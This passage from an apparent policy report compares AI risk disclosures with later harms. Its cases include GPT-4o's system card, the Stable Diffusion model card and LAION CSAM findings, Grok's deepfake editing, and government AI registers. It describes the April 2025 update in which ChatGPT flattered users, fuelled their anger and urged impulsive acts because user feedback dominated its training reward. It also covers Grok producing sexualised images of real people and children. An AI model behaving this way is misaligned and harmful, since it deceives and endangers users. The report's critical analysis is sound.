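OpenAI had named phishing, impersonation and pretexting and explained how a language model would help with them, but it had not said whom the swindlers would target. Fraud therefore also counts as partly foreseen. The estimate of hundreds of victims comes mainly from what the swindlers typed into ChatGPT, and OpenAI could not verify it. These reports also don't show how many people the same gangs would have cheated without AI. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* describes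 another Cambodian operation in August 2026, which combined romance fraud with fake investments and police impersonation.

An auditor who checked the 2019 and 2020 forecasts in early 2022 would have been right to label much of this "unrealised", but that label would have been misleading four years later. When a forecast risk has no time limit, it needs to be checked again as the technology improves.

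### What the GPT-4o system card warned about

In May 2024, OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that works with speech, images and text. The text version was already in use when OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) appeared on 8 August. The company concentrated on risks from the new voice feature and said it had found no risks from text and images beyond those in earlier system cards.

One section of the system card covers users who treat the model as human and come to rely on it emotionally. OpenAI thought a realistic voice could make this more likely. It wrote that users might form relationships with the AI, "reducing their need for human interaction", which could help lonely people but might harm healthy relationships. It also thought users could become dependent on a model that remembers details about them and completes tasks for them.

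OpenAI's evidence was that some early testers had used language that suggested a bond with the model. It quoted one example, "This is our last day together," and did not report how many testers had used such language or how often. A tester whose access was about to end could have said this half in jest, and OpenAI said that the cases seemed benign.

The tests were also poorly suited to measuring dependence. More than 100 outside testers from 29 countries tried to provoke unsafe behaviour between March and June 2024. The first group had only single exchanges with the model, and the later groups had longer conversations. The testers were experts working for a few weeks or months, whereas dependence is more likely to develop in someone who talks to the model every night because they have nobody else to talk to. OpenAI acknowledged that it needed more varied users and longer studies.

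OpenAI scored its models on four other risks: cyberattacks, biological or similar threats, persuasion, and autonomy. It would not deploy a model that scored "high" on any of them until safeguards had reduced the score. To assess the risk of cyberattacks, for example, it tested GPT-4o on 172 hacking tasks. The persuasion tests measured whether the model could change political opinions, not whether it could reinforce a distressed person's beliefs. Emotional reliance had no score and could not block a release. The company proposed only to "further study the potential for emotional reliance".

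Even so, OpenAI paid more attention to the subject than most developers did. In the model cards that Rao and colleagues collected, only 0.6% of risk mentions concerned overreliance and loss of human control. OpenAI named the harm, identified users as the victims and described how it might happen.

OpenAI also carried out some of the research it had promised. In March 2025 it and the MIT Media Lab published an analysis of ChatGPT conversations and a four-week trial with almost 1,000 people. Participants who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. The researchers randomly assigned people to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation, but participants chose how long to use the chatbot. The trial therefore could not establish whether heavy use made people lonely or lonely people used the chatbot more.

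This work did not reach the people who approved new versions of the model. In May 2025 the company admitted that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of its deployment process.

### How an update made ChatGPT flatter its users

Sycophancy in a language model is a tendency to tell users what they want to hear, even if it is false or bad for them. In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how this happened, and reports that besides flattering users, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

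#### The change in training

After a model has learned from a large body of text, OpenAI trains it further on examples of good answers. OpenAI then has the model answer many questions and scores the answers with several "reward signals", such as whether an answer is correct, safe or helpful. This training makes high-scoring answers more likely, so the model's behavior depends on how much weight each signal has.

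The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a reply. An invented example shows how this could encourage flattery. A user asks about a reckless business plan. The main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, but user feedback gives them 0.3 and 0.9. If feedback has 10% of the weight, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.54. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.66 to 0.60, and the training will favour it.

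OpenAI believes something like this occurred. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it alone. Together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The company presented this as an early assessment and did not publish the weights.

#### The tests and the release

Before the launch, OpenAI tested the model with questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, and the results were generally good. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mainly with malicious users, although the company also tested answers about suicide and health. It then gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it.

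Some of the employees who tried out the model said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. The company decided to rely on the favourable numbers despite these concerns.

The trial with users was a poor check for sycophancy because OpenAI had trained the model partly on what users liked, and a flattering model would do well in both the training and the trial. An independent test could have given the model a series of bad plans and counted how often it praised them. OpenAI had no such test in its launch process, although its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time.

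OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night the company changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. The company did not estimate how many of them had received harmful advice.

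#### What OpenAI said it had missed

OpenAI admitted that its test questions were not broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy and that its user trial had not measured it. It said it should have listened to the testers. It had not announced the update, which it expected to be subtle, and its release notes gave too little information. It promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when they were hard to measure, to test for sycophancy, and to publish the known limitations of later updates.

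The company also wrote that people were using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" much more than they had a year earlier, and that this had not been a primary focus. This only partly explains the gap in its tests, because the company had raised the possibility of emotional reliance in a system card nine months before.

The best label for the April update is "not assessed". OpenAI tested the update internally but published no assessment before releasing it to users. The company wrote system cards for major launches, but the one for GPT-4o covered an earlier version. Similarly, the ArriveCAN assessment did not cover the release that sent out quarantine orders.

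### Lawsuits over users' mental health

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. That August, his parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco. They allege that he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to treat it as his closest confidant, and that it discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death. They also allege that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o to market and later loosened its rules for conversations about suicide.

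OpenAI denies responsibility. In its November 2025 reply to the court, it argued that Adam Raine had suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had urged him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had broken the company's terms, which forbid people under 18 to use the service without a parent's consent. His parents' lawyers replied that the company was blaming a child for using its product as designed.

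Adam Raine died two weeks before the sycophantic update, so the update cannot have contributed to his death. If his parents' account is right, the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI regarded as normal was already dangerous, and restoring the earlier model at the end of April did not remove the danger.

Seven more lawsuits followed in November 2025. Families brought four of them over suicides, and three users brought the others, claiming that ChatGPT had drawn them into delusions or other mental health crises. By October 2026 there were more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms.

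The state of Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight other states followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, particularly for children, when it was not. The complaints describe delusions that the chatbot encouraged, dangerous medical advice, and conversations in which it helped with suicide or violence or did not try to prevent them. OpenAI says that its protections for different age groups lead the industry and that it wants to work with the states on rules for all companies.

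In such cases, OpenAI can point to the system card as a public warning about emotional reliance. The states can use the same passage as evidence that the company knew of the danger while it reassured the public. But the passage is about people who might see less of their friends, and it does not mention suicide, psychosis or children as part of that risk.

These complaints contain allegations, not findings, and the hardest to prove is that ChatGPT caused a death. About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. Among 800 million users, roughly the number ChatGPT had in late 2025, that rate would mean about 70,000 deaths a year even if the chatbot had no effect. Some of those people would have discussed their plans with it. A transcript can show that the chatbot gave dangerous answers, which is bad in itself, but a court must still decide whether those answers contributed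 to the death.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

On 27 October 2025 OpenAI published its first estimates of how many users show signs of serious distress or strong attachment in a given week. The figures in the last column are OpenAI's percentages multiplied by 800 million weekly users.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
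| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

One person can appear in more than one row, so the numbers should not be added. OpenAI warned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, and that its estimates might change as its methods improved. As with live facial recognition, false alarms matter more when true cases are rare. If a detector wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 ordinary users, those false alarms could make up two-thirds of the estimate for suicidal planning.

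The first two rows do not measure harm caused by ChatGPT. Many people have suicidal thoughts or psychotic episodes without ever using a chatbot, and a person in crisis may turn to ChatGPT because it is available at any hour. To find out whether ChatGPT makes these problems worse, researchers would need to follow similar people who use it to different degrees. The third row is closer to the harm described in the system card, because nobody can become attached to ChatGPT without using it. But attachment is not always harmful, as OpenAI noted in 2024.

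When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users protested that the company soon restored the old model for paying customers. The protests are further evidence that the attachment is real. They also complicate the remedy, since withdrawing a model to protect dependent users may distress them.

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could become less reliable in long conversations, as parts of the model's safety training wore off. For example, a chatbot might at first refer a suicidal user to a helpline, but many messages later give an answer that broke the company's rules. This evidence comes from the company itself and does not depend on the outcome of any lawsuit. It also shows that a better test in 2024 would have needed conversations as long as those of the most dependent users.

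Emotional attachment counts as foreseen, because OpenAI named it, identified the people at risk and gave a plausible cause, though it may have overestimated the importance of the voice feature. The deaths and delusions described in the lawsuits would count as partly foreseen at most, even if the courts accept every allegation. In either case, OpenAI's response to the warning was weak, because it studied the risk for months without making it grounds for delaying a release.

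### What later system cards measure

OpenAI now tests for both problems. The GPT-5 system card, published in August 2025, included results for sycophancy, and the company said that the share of sycophantic replies in its test had fallen from 14.5% with GPT-4o to less than 6% with GPT-5. An addendum in October compared the August version of ChatGPT's default model with an updated one and introduced separate tests for unhealthy emotional dependence and mental health emergencies. OpenAI promised to make these tests standard for later models.

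OpenAI reported large improvements on difficult test conversations.

| Subject of the conversation | Acceptable replies, August version | Acceptable replies, October version |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% |
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 27% | 92% |

The August figures show how often a model could fail on a risk its developer had named a year earlier. OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were hard, so the figures do not mean that half of ordinary replies to emotionally reliant users were unacceptable. If OpenAI had run the test before the August launch, it would have had results to weigh against the pressure to release.

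The new tests are limited because OpenAI writes the rules for an acceptable reply and another language model does the grading. Even the clinicians whom the company consulted agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time about whether a reply was desirable. A test result of 97% therefore means that the company's grading model rated almost all the replies acceptable, and a panel of doctors might accept fewer.

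The tests also judge what the model writes, whereas the concern in the 2024 system card was what happens to users "over longer periods of time". Reading 200 replies in an evening could harm a lonely teenager even if each reply follows every rule. OpenAI could study this by offering a random selection of heavy users reminders to take a break or a less affectionate version of the model, then asking everyone in the study months later about their sleep, friendships and state of mind.

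## Image generators: Stable Diffusion's model card and Grok's image editing

The 2022 model card for Stable Diffusion, an image generator, listed several kinds of harmful images, but mostly as things that users must not make or share. Sexual deepfakes had been public knowledge for years by December 2025, when the social network X let people edit photographs with the chatbot Grok. X's annual risk reports did not mention Grok.

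### What Stable Diffusion's developers warned about

Stable Diffusion turns a written description into a picture. University researchers in Munich developed it with the companies Runway and Stability AI, and from August 2022 anyone could download it and run it on a home computer. It was trained on pictures and captions from LAION-5B, a collection of more than five billion links to images on the open web. The German nonprofit LAION compiled the collection. Stability AI funded its compilation, according to 404 Media.

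Hugging Face's model card *Stable Diffusion v1-4* restricts the model to research, but it counts making artworks and building creative tools as research, so the restriction excluded very little. The card lists demeaning portrayals, impersonation without consent, disinformation, extreme violence, and sharing copyrighted material against its terms of use as misuse. This list is long for a model card, since malicious use made up only 4% of the warnings Rao and colleagues counted.

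The model card's entry on sexual content concerns the consent of people who might see the picture. It does not cover a stranger altering a picture of someone to undress them. The closest warning is about impersonation, and it does not mention sex.

Stable Diffusion's developers copied the misuse section of their model card from DALL-E Mini's and wrote that it "applies in the same way" to their own model. DALL-E Mini was a small, free imitation of OpenAI's image generator, and the faces it drew were usually too smeared to be mistaken for photographs. Stable Diffusion was much better, though its card lists badly drawn faces as a limitation. That defect also gave people some protection from realistic fakes, but users soon overcame it by training the model further on photographs of one person.

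The list of misuses also had a legal purpose. *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (Rombach and Esser, 2022) and an accompanying licence file forbade users to distribute harmful images, including those described in the card's misuse section. A licence gives a developer grounds to complain about a user, but it cannot stop someone who has already downloaded the model, and the developer usually doesn't know who that person is.

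The developers were more open about their own choices in the limitations section, which DeepInfra's *Stable Diffusion v1-4* also reproduces. They wrote that LAION-5B contained adult material and that the model was "not fit for product use without additional safety mechanisms". They had not removed duplicate pictures from the data, and the model had memorised some of them. They also warned that it had learned mainly from English captions and would work less well in other languages.

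Stable Diffusion's developers expected the English captions to leave other cultures poorly represented. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, 2023) took the 100 training images closest to the caption "<country> body" for each country and counted how many were nude. For Japan the share was over 90%, against a global average of 22%, and three other Asian countries were also among the top five. Images the model generated showed the same bias. The developers had warned of cultural bias but not that the model would sexualise Asian people, so they foresaw this harm only in part.

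### Child abuse images in the training data

In December 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported that LAION-5B included links to child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Thiel's team at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied abuse of the internet, relied largely on hashing. Hashing software reduces a picture to a short code and compares that code with those of known illegal pictures, so researchers can find matches without looking at the images.

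Researchers found at least 1,008 child sexual abuse images in the LAION-5B dataset and suspected thousands more, according to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*. The count is a minimum because they examined only part of the dataset, according to SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023), and because hashing misses any image that investigators have not yet recorded.

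Even so, 1,008 images are only about one in five million of the links. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* emphasises that models such as Stable Diffusion learned directly from this material, but so few images may have had little effect on what the model can generate. A model that has learned from pornography and from ordinary photographs of children can combine the two, so the adult material, which the model card did mention, may have contributed more to its ability to generate new abuse images. The children in the original images suffer a separate harm, because a public dataset helped people find and copy images of their abuse.

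LAION withdrew the dataset after the report. 404 Media found public chat messages in which the nonprofit's leaders discussed the possibility that their software would collect such images. Stability AI replied that it had trained its models on a filtered part of LAION-5B and had added protections against misuse.

Google had similar information but kept its image generator, Imagen, private in 2022. It had built Imagen partly on LAION data and made the decision after an audit of that data found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes, as Fortune (2023) reports. A developer could therefore have found the problem before release and treated it as a reason to wait. OpenAI told reporters that it did not use LAION data.

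Criminals did use open image models to make new child abuse images. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Generative ML and CSAM*, a joint study with the child safety group Thorn, found that people were also using the open-source techniques behind increasingly realistic adult pictures to make child abuse material. Common Sense Media's *Stable Diffusion*, a review by an American charity that rates media for families, reports that people had sold lifelike images, made with the model, of babies and toddlers being abused. Stability AI tried to prevent this in a later version, but anyone with a copy of the model can remove the protections.

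The card mentions sexual content but not children, so these harms count as partly foreseen at most. Sexual deepfakes of adults also count as partly foreseen, because the developers considered unwilling viewers and impersonation but did not connect them.

### The copyright suits

The card's copyright entries concern users who share copyrighted pictures, or altered versions of them, without permission. In January 2023, three American artists sued Stability AI itself in California, and the picture agency Getty Images began a case against it in London. The artists and Getty both argued that the company had used copyrighted pictures for training without permission.

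Getty dropped its claim about training during the London trial in June 2025 because it could not show that the training had taken place in Britain. That November, the High Court rejected its main remaining copyright claim, that the model itself was an illegal copy that Stability AI had brought into the country. The judge reasoned that the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, do not store the pictures. Getty won only a narrow trademark claim, because early versions of the model had sometimes reproduced its watermark. It later got permission to appeal the copyright ruling.

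In August 2024, a federal judge in California allowed the artists' main copyright claims to proceed. He found it plausible that the model contained their work in some form, but he was deciding only whether they had an arguable case.

The developers' admission that the model memorised some images is relevant to both cases. A model that can closely reproduce a photograph must hold some information about it, even if nobody can point to a stored file. The card therefore describes the technical fact at the centre of the dispute, but lists it as a limitation and doesn't connect it to copyright. If the courts decide that the training was unlawful, the harm to artists will count as partly foreseen, because the developers mentioned copyright violations but expected someone else to commit them.

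### What Grok's editing feature allowed

Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which merged with X in March 2025, makes Grok. X introduced Grok's image editing in late December 2025, according to iKNOW Politics. JURIST's *EU launches probe into sexual deepfakes on X* explains that a user could type an instruction under any photo on the site and Grok would return a realistic altered version. Grok often posted the result publicly, where the person in the photo and their followers could see it.

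Users asked Grok to undress real people. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes pictures in which Grok undressed children, placed them in sexualised positions or showed them suffering physical harm.

This way of misusing image generators was already known. Stanford and Thorn had described the technique in 2023, and websites that undress people in photos were so well established that the British regulator Ofcom had fined one for weak age checks. But someone who wanted such a picture had previously needed technical skill or a specialised site, and then had to find an audience. With Grok, users could find a photograph, edit it and share the result, all on X.

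Most of what xAI had published about this danger was addressed to users. Its acceptable use policy banned pornographic depictions of real people and the sexualisation of children, but such a policy does not show how often the software will produce banned images when users request them. The model cards xAI published in 2025 dealt mainly with its language models, including how often they refused harmful requests. xAI had reason to doubt that its software would refuse, because journalists had reported in August 2025 that its video generator, which had a "spicy" setting, produced topless clips of the singer Taylor Swift.

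Vergnolle cites a Washington Post report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while the chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of the year.

### How researchers estimated the number of images

AI Forensics, a nonprofit in Paris, collected about 50,000 requests to Grok and more than 20,000 of the pictures it made between 25 December and 1 January. According to Creatives Unite's *EU Orders X to Preserve Data Amid Sexualised Deepfakes Furore*, 53% of the pictures showed people in underwear, bikinis or similarly little clothing. This figure covers only the pictures AI Forensics collected, not all the pictures Grok made.

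The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* cites a total of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, from the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. CCDH also made a broader estimate that included men and children. It examined a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok posted over 11 days, judged about 65% of the sample to be sexualised and applied that share to the whole. This gave about 3 million sexualised images, or roughly 190 a minute. Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026) repeats the 3 million figure.

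CCDH used the same method to estimate that about 23,000 images sexualised children. That figure depends on only about 100 pictures in the sample, so chance alone could make it wrong by about a fifth in either direction. The researchers also had to judge age by appearance. Child Helpline International's *EU Agrees to Ban AI Nudifying Tools and AI-Generated CSAM* and Vergnolle both call all 23,000 images CSAM, but the legal definition may not cover every picture CCDH considered sexualised.

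The total of 3 million counts pictures rather than victims. Some of the pictures may show invented people, or users who edited photographs of themselves, and one person can appear in many. Even if only one picture in 100 showed a real person who had not agreed to it, there would have been 30,000 such pictures in 11 days.

### How X responded

X at first held users responsible. Its safety team wrote that anyone "using or prompting Grok to make illegal content" would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, in a statement quoted in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). On 9 January X limited the image tools of its Grok account to paying subscribers. Days later it announced that the account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes, and said it had zero tolerance for child sexual exploitation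 and non-consensual nudity.

Musk said in mid-January that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok, that any exceptions would result from hostile prompts, and that the company would fix the problem. His statement is compatible with CCDH's estimate, because a picture can sexualise a child without showing nudity.

The new limits did not apply to Grok's built-in assistant, according to a Politico report cited in BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on ‘Nudification’ Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal* (2026). The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Reuters also found Grok still making sexualised images when users explicitly said the people shown had not consented.

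Stable Diffusion's developers had also made users responsible for misuse, but they had a better reason than X did. Once people had downloaded the model, the developers could not see what users made or stop them. X processed every request on computers that its own group controlled. Its changes in January show that it could restrict the feature within weeks, and it could have set the same limits before launch. In 2022, Stable Diffusion's developers had to decide whether to release the model at all, and a list of forbidden uses did not help them decide.

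### The duty to assess risks before launch

Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess the "systemic" risks of their services every year. These risks include the spread of illegal content, gender-based violence, and harm to children or to people's mental health. Platforms must also do an assessment before introducing any feature likely to have a critical impact on these risks. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable and effective measures against the risks they find.

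The extra assessment matters because an annual report can be almost a year old when a company launches a new feature. Canada's directive on automated decisions has a similar rule, which officials did not follow when they changed ArriveCAN. The DSA does not give a numerical test for "critical", so each company has to judge whether a feature qualifies, but it would find it hard to argue that a tool for altering any photograph on a social network falls below the threshold.

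Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok or assessed it as a risk. In one report, X called child abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but concluded that it had the risk under control and classified the material's spread as a "low risk item". The sections on protecting minors dealt mostly with checking users' ages, which doesn't stop an adult from altering a child's picture.

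Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok, which X might say is a separate service. She concluded that the reports should have covered Grok, because each of the three forms in which it is available is either part of X or a related system. Her study is not a ruling, and it is unclear from the reports whether X wrote an unpublished assessment of the editing feature. On the public record, the harm counts as "not assessed".

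### The European and British investigations

On 26 January 2026 the European Commission opened a formal investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's features. It is also checking whether X prepared a special risk report and sent it to the Commission before launch (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission wrote that the risks "seem to have materialised". According to IT-Online, the Commission had sent X questions about Grok on 19 September 2025, three months before the editing feature appeared. X therefore knew that the regulator was interested in the chatbot, though not necessarily in its images.

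The Commission had not reached a decision on Grok by 3 December 2026, when it announced a preliminary finding against Meta under the same rules for failing to assess and reduce the risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) states that Meta had identified this risk in its first four annual reports, but that the risk remained largely unchanged. The Commission can therefore fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover if it identifies a risk but does too little to reduce it. The Commission had opened the Meta case in April 2024, and at that pace a preliminary finding on Grok would come in late 2028.

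Ofcom started earlier, contacting X on 5 January. It gave X four days to explain itself and opened an investigation on 12 January (Ofcom, 2026). The UK's Online Safety Act requires a platform to assess the risk that users will see illegal content, and to update that assessment before making a significant change to its service. The public cannot easily check whether X did so, because platforms don't have to send their assessments even to Ofcom unless it formally asks.

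According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom decided in February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction for this investigation, then announced that its researchers would run accounts to test X and Grok. In October Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and complaints, after X closed a gap that had let some users see pornography without an age check. That gap was not directly related to the reports about Grok. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, lists the case as open and mentions no provisional finding against X. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

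The EU has meanwhile written a more direct rule, which applies from 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). It prohibits putting AI systems on the market for making sexual images of people without their consent or child abuse material. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps*, it also covers systems sold without reasonable safety measures against such use. A company can therefore break the rule even if its terms of use forbid the images.

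Vergnolle questions whether new prohibitions are a better remedy than vigorous enforcement of the DSA. The ban also depends on national authorities, and The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament were concerned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing it.

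## Government AI registers and the Mobile Fortify app

Many governments now list their algorithms in public AI registers, but studies from 2026 of the registers in Canada, Britain, Germany and the United States found that entries often contain little or nothing about what could go wrong. US agencies have to describe potential impacts only for systems that they themselves class as "high-impact". One of these is Mobile Fortify, an app that immigration agents use to scan people's faces in the street. In January 2026, eight months after agents began using it, the agency wrote in the app's entry that it would identify the potential impacts later.

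### What registers ask about risk

Canada published its first government-wide AI register in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) examined all 409 systems on it, which belong to 42 of more than 200 federal organisations. An entry lists the system's purpose, users, stage of development, capabilities, data sources, intended results and supplier. The paper describes no field for risks.

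The researchers counted the answers in the standard fields and then coded the free text, partly by how each entry treated uncertainty. Some entries described the system as a pilot or an experiment. Others included promises of accuracy and consistency, even for error-prone tasks such as checking identity documents. A third group did not mention error. The coding depended on the researchers' judgement, and the study does not give the size of each group.

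The missing information matters most for systems that single people out. The Canadian border agency's Fuzzy Search flags high-risk travellers and goods using 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system on the register. Das and colleagues found almost nothing in its entry about how officers review the flags. ArriveCAN had shown that such a review protects travellers only if its outcome determines what happens to them next.

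Few entries showed a completed algorithmic impact assessment, and in an earlier count that the researchers cite, only 4% of 303 automated tools had a published government assessment. These figures do not show how often departments broke the rules. About 86% of the registered systems are for government staff, and many of these, such as tools for translation, search or drafting, probably do not need an assessment. The register may also omit systems that do affect the public. For example, it does not name Chinook, software that immigration officers have used to process visa and permit applications.

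German agencies have a form for reporting some risks but have left much of it blank. Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato (2026), in *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?*, turned a proposal for a national register into a checklist and used it to audit the two main German platforms. In May 2026, the federal administration's platform described 115 active systems and 205 that agencies were planning or retiring. Its form has fields for a DPIA, but they were blank for every system the researchers analysed. The platform also gives systems a risk class but doesn't explain it. The second platform lists 1,305 projects, mainly from research and industry, and publishes no information about their risks.

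Peljto and colleagues could check only what any visitor can see, so an agency may have written a DPIA and not uploaded it. Their checklist also gives a missing logo the same weight as a missing fundamental rights assessment, so the number of failed items is a poor measure of how bad a platform is. The empty DPIA fields are better evidence, because the platform's designers evidently thought the information belonged there.

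China's register requires much more. Before a company can legally launch certain public-facing algorithms, it must register them and send the regulator a security self-assessment, using a template for that type of algorithm. Pi, Li and Singh (2026) compared this system with the British one in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance*. The Chinese authorities publish only basic facts, such as an algorithm's name, category and purpose, so outsiders cannot compare what the companies predicted with what happened. The researchers also could not see how carefully officials check the submissions.

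### Britain's unverified records

British officials publish far more of each record than Chinese officials do, but nobody is required to check what they publish. Britain's register held fewer than ten records in 2022 and roughly 80 by 2025, after the government made the register compulsory for central departments. The standard form covers impact assessments and measures to reduce risk. Each organisation decides which changes are important enough to report, and faces no formal penalty for leaving a record out of date.

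A record added to the register in 2022 covers a tool that Hampshire and Thames Valley police were developing to help officers grade the risk of further domestic abuse. If such a tool rated a dangerous case too low, a victim could go without protection. According to Pi and colleagues, the record describes the tool's purpose, data sources and 46 risk factors. It contains no impact assessment, but says the police would provide one before deployment.

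By 2025 nobody had added the assessment or updated the record. The police forces had put the tool on hold, but readers could learn this only from other sources. The forces may not have broken their promise, because they had promised an assessment before deployment and may never have deployed the tool. But a reader who relied on the register could not tell whether the project had been abandoned or officers were already using the tool without an assessment.

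A record can also omit warnings an organisation has written down elsewhere, as with the Universal Credit advances model. A blank in a register is therefore weak evidence that officials did not think of a harm, though it is better evidence that the people affected had no warning.

Registration may still improve decisions inside government. Peljto and colleagues summarise a 2024 study of the Dutch register by Esther Nieuwenhuizen, who found that filling in an entry made civil servants consider whether a system was justified and how they managed its risks. But only 5% of the entries included a fundamental rights assessment. Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check was unusually complete by comparison.

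### US inventories and the high-impact class

US agencies must answer detailed questions about risk, but only for some of their AI systems. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) compared the inventories for 2023, 2024 and 2025, which grew from 710 entries to 3,611. Three of the four researchers had also worked on the Canadian study. The entries have no permanent identifiers, so the team matched them by name, description and office, and checked the less certain matches by hand. They found 1,332 uses of AI listed in both 2024 and 2025.

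In 2024 an agency had to mark a use as "rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting" if its output was a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. In 2025 a single "high-impact" class, covering the same kinds of effects, replaced both labels. Of the 272 matched uses that had carried one of the old labels, 228 entered the new class. For the other 44, about one in six, agencies no longer had to report impact assessments, monitoring or ways to appeal.

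Agencies marked 16 of the 44 "presumed high-impact, but not high-impact", which required them to justify the change in writing. They moved the other 28 straight to "not high-impact", which required no explanation, and gave no reason for 18 of those. The Justice Department used the same sentence to justify all 32 of its uses in the "presumed" category.

One of those 32 was LexisNexis Accurint. The department described its outputs in the same words in 2024 and 2025, but in 2025 it no longer classed the tool as rights-impacting. The department had left the question about an impact assessment blank in 2024, and the question no longer applied in 2025.

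Agencies can also disagree about the same tool. PATTERN, which estimates the risk that a prisoner will reoffend, appears twice in the 2025 inventory. The Office of Justice Programs classed it as high-impact but the Federal Bureau of Prisons did not, so only the Office of Justice Programs had to answer the questions about risk.

Some of the 44 changes may have been correct. An official who had been too cautious in 2024 could have lowered the classification a year later, but outsiders cannot judge the change unless the agency gives a reason. Das and colleagues studied what agencies reported rather than what they did, so an agency may have assessed a system that it no longer had to report on. Their matching may also have missed systems that were renamed or changed a great deal.

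The inventories can also be inaccurate. GAO, Congress's audit office, recommended that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) add steps to verify its entries. The department agreed, but GAO still lists the recommendation as open.

### Whether an entry can count as a forecast

The most relevant question in the 2025 inventory is about the potential impacts of a deployed high-impact system. Agencies left it blank for 102 of these systems, or 45%. The Department of Veterans Affairs accounted for 94 of the blanks. It later completed most of its risk answers and reclassified the remaining systems, so the 45% mostly reflects one department's late reporting. Das and colleagues sorted the answers agencies did give into four kinds.

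| Kind of answer | Example | Could events prove it right or wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| The agency will identify the impacts later | A tool that scores job applicants' CVs | No |
| The agency followed a procedure | Justice Department entries that refer to its "AI governance practices" | No |
| Staff will deal with an error | Cases that go to a "manual resolution queue" | Partly: it names an error but assumes that staff will correct it |
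| The system may make a particular error | A passenger-screening model that may unfairly target some types of traveller | Yes |

Only the last kind is useful as a forecast. The passenger-screening entry names a harm and a cause, algorithmic bias, but not which travellers might be harmed or how often. If an audit later showed that the model flagged one nationality too often, the harm would count as partly foreseen.

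The entry for Hurricane Score came closer to describing a consequence for an individual. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people who are in the United States unlawfully, used this score to rate how likely someone was to abscond while their case was pending. In the 2025 entry, ICE acknowledged that a wrong score could lead to requirements that were too strict or too lenient. The 2024 entry had listed false positives and bias as sources of error, but the 2025 entry omitted bias without explanation.

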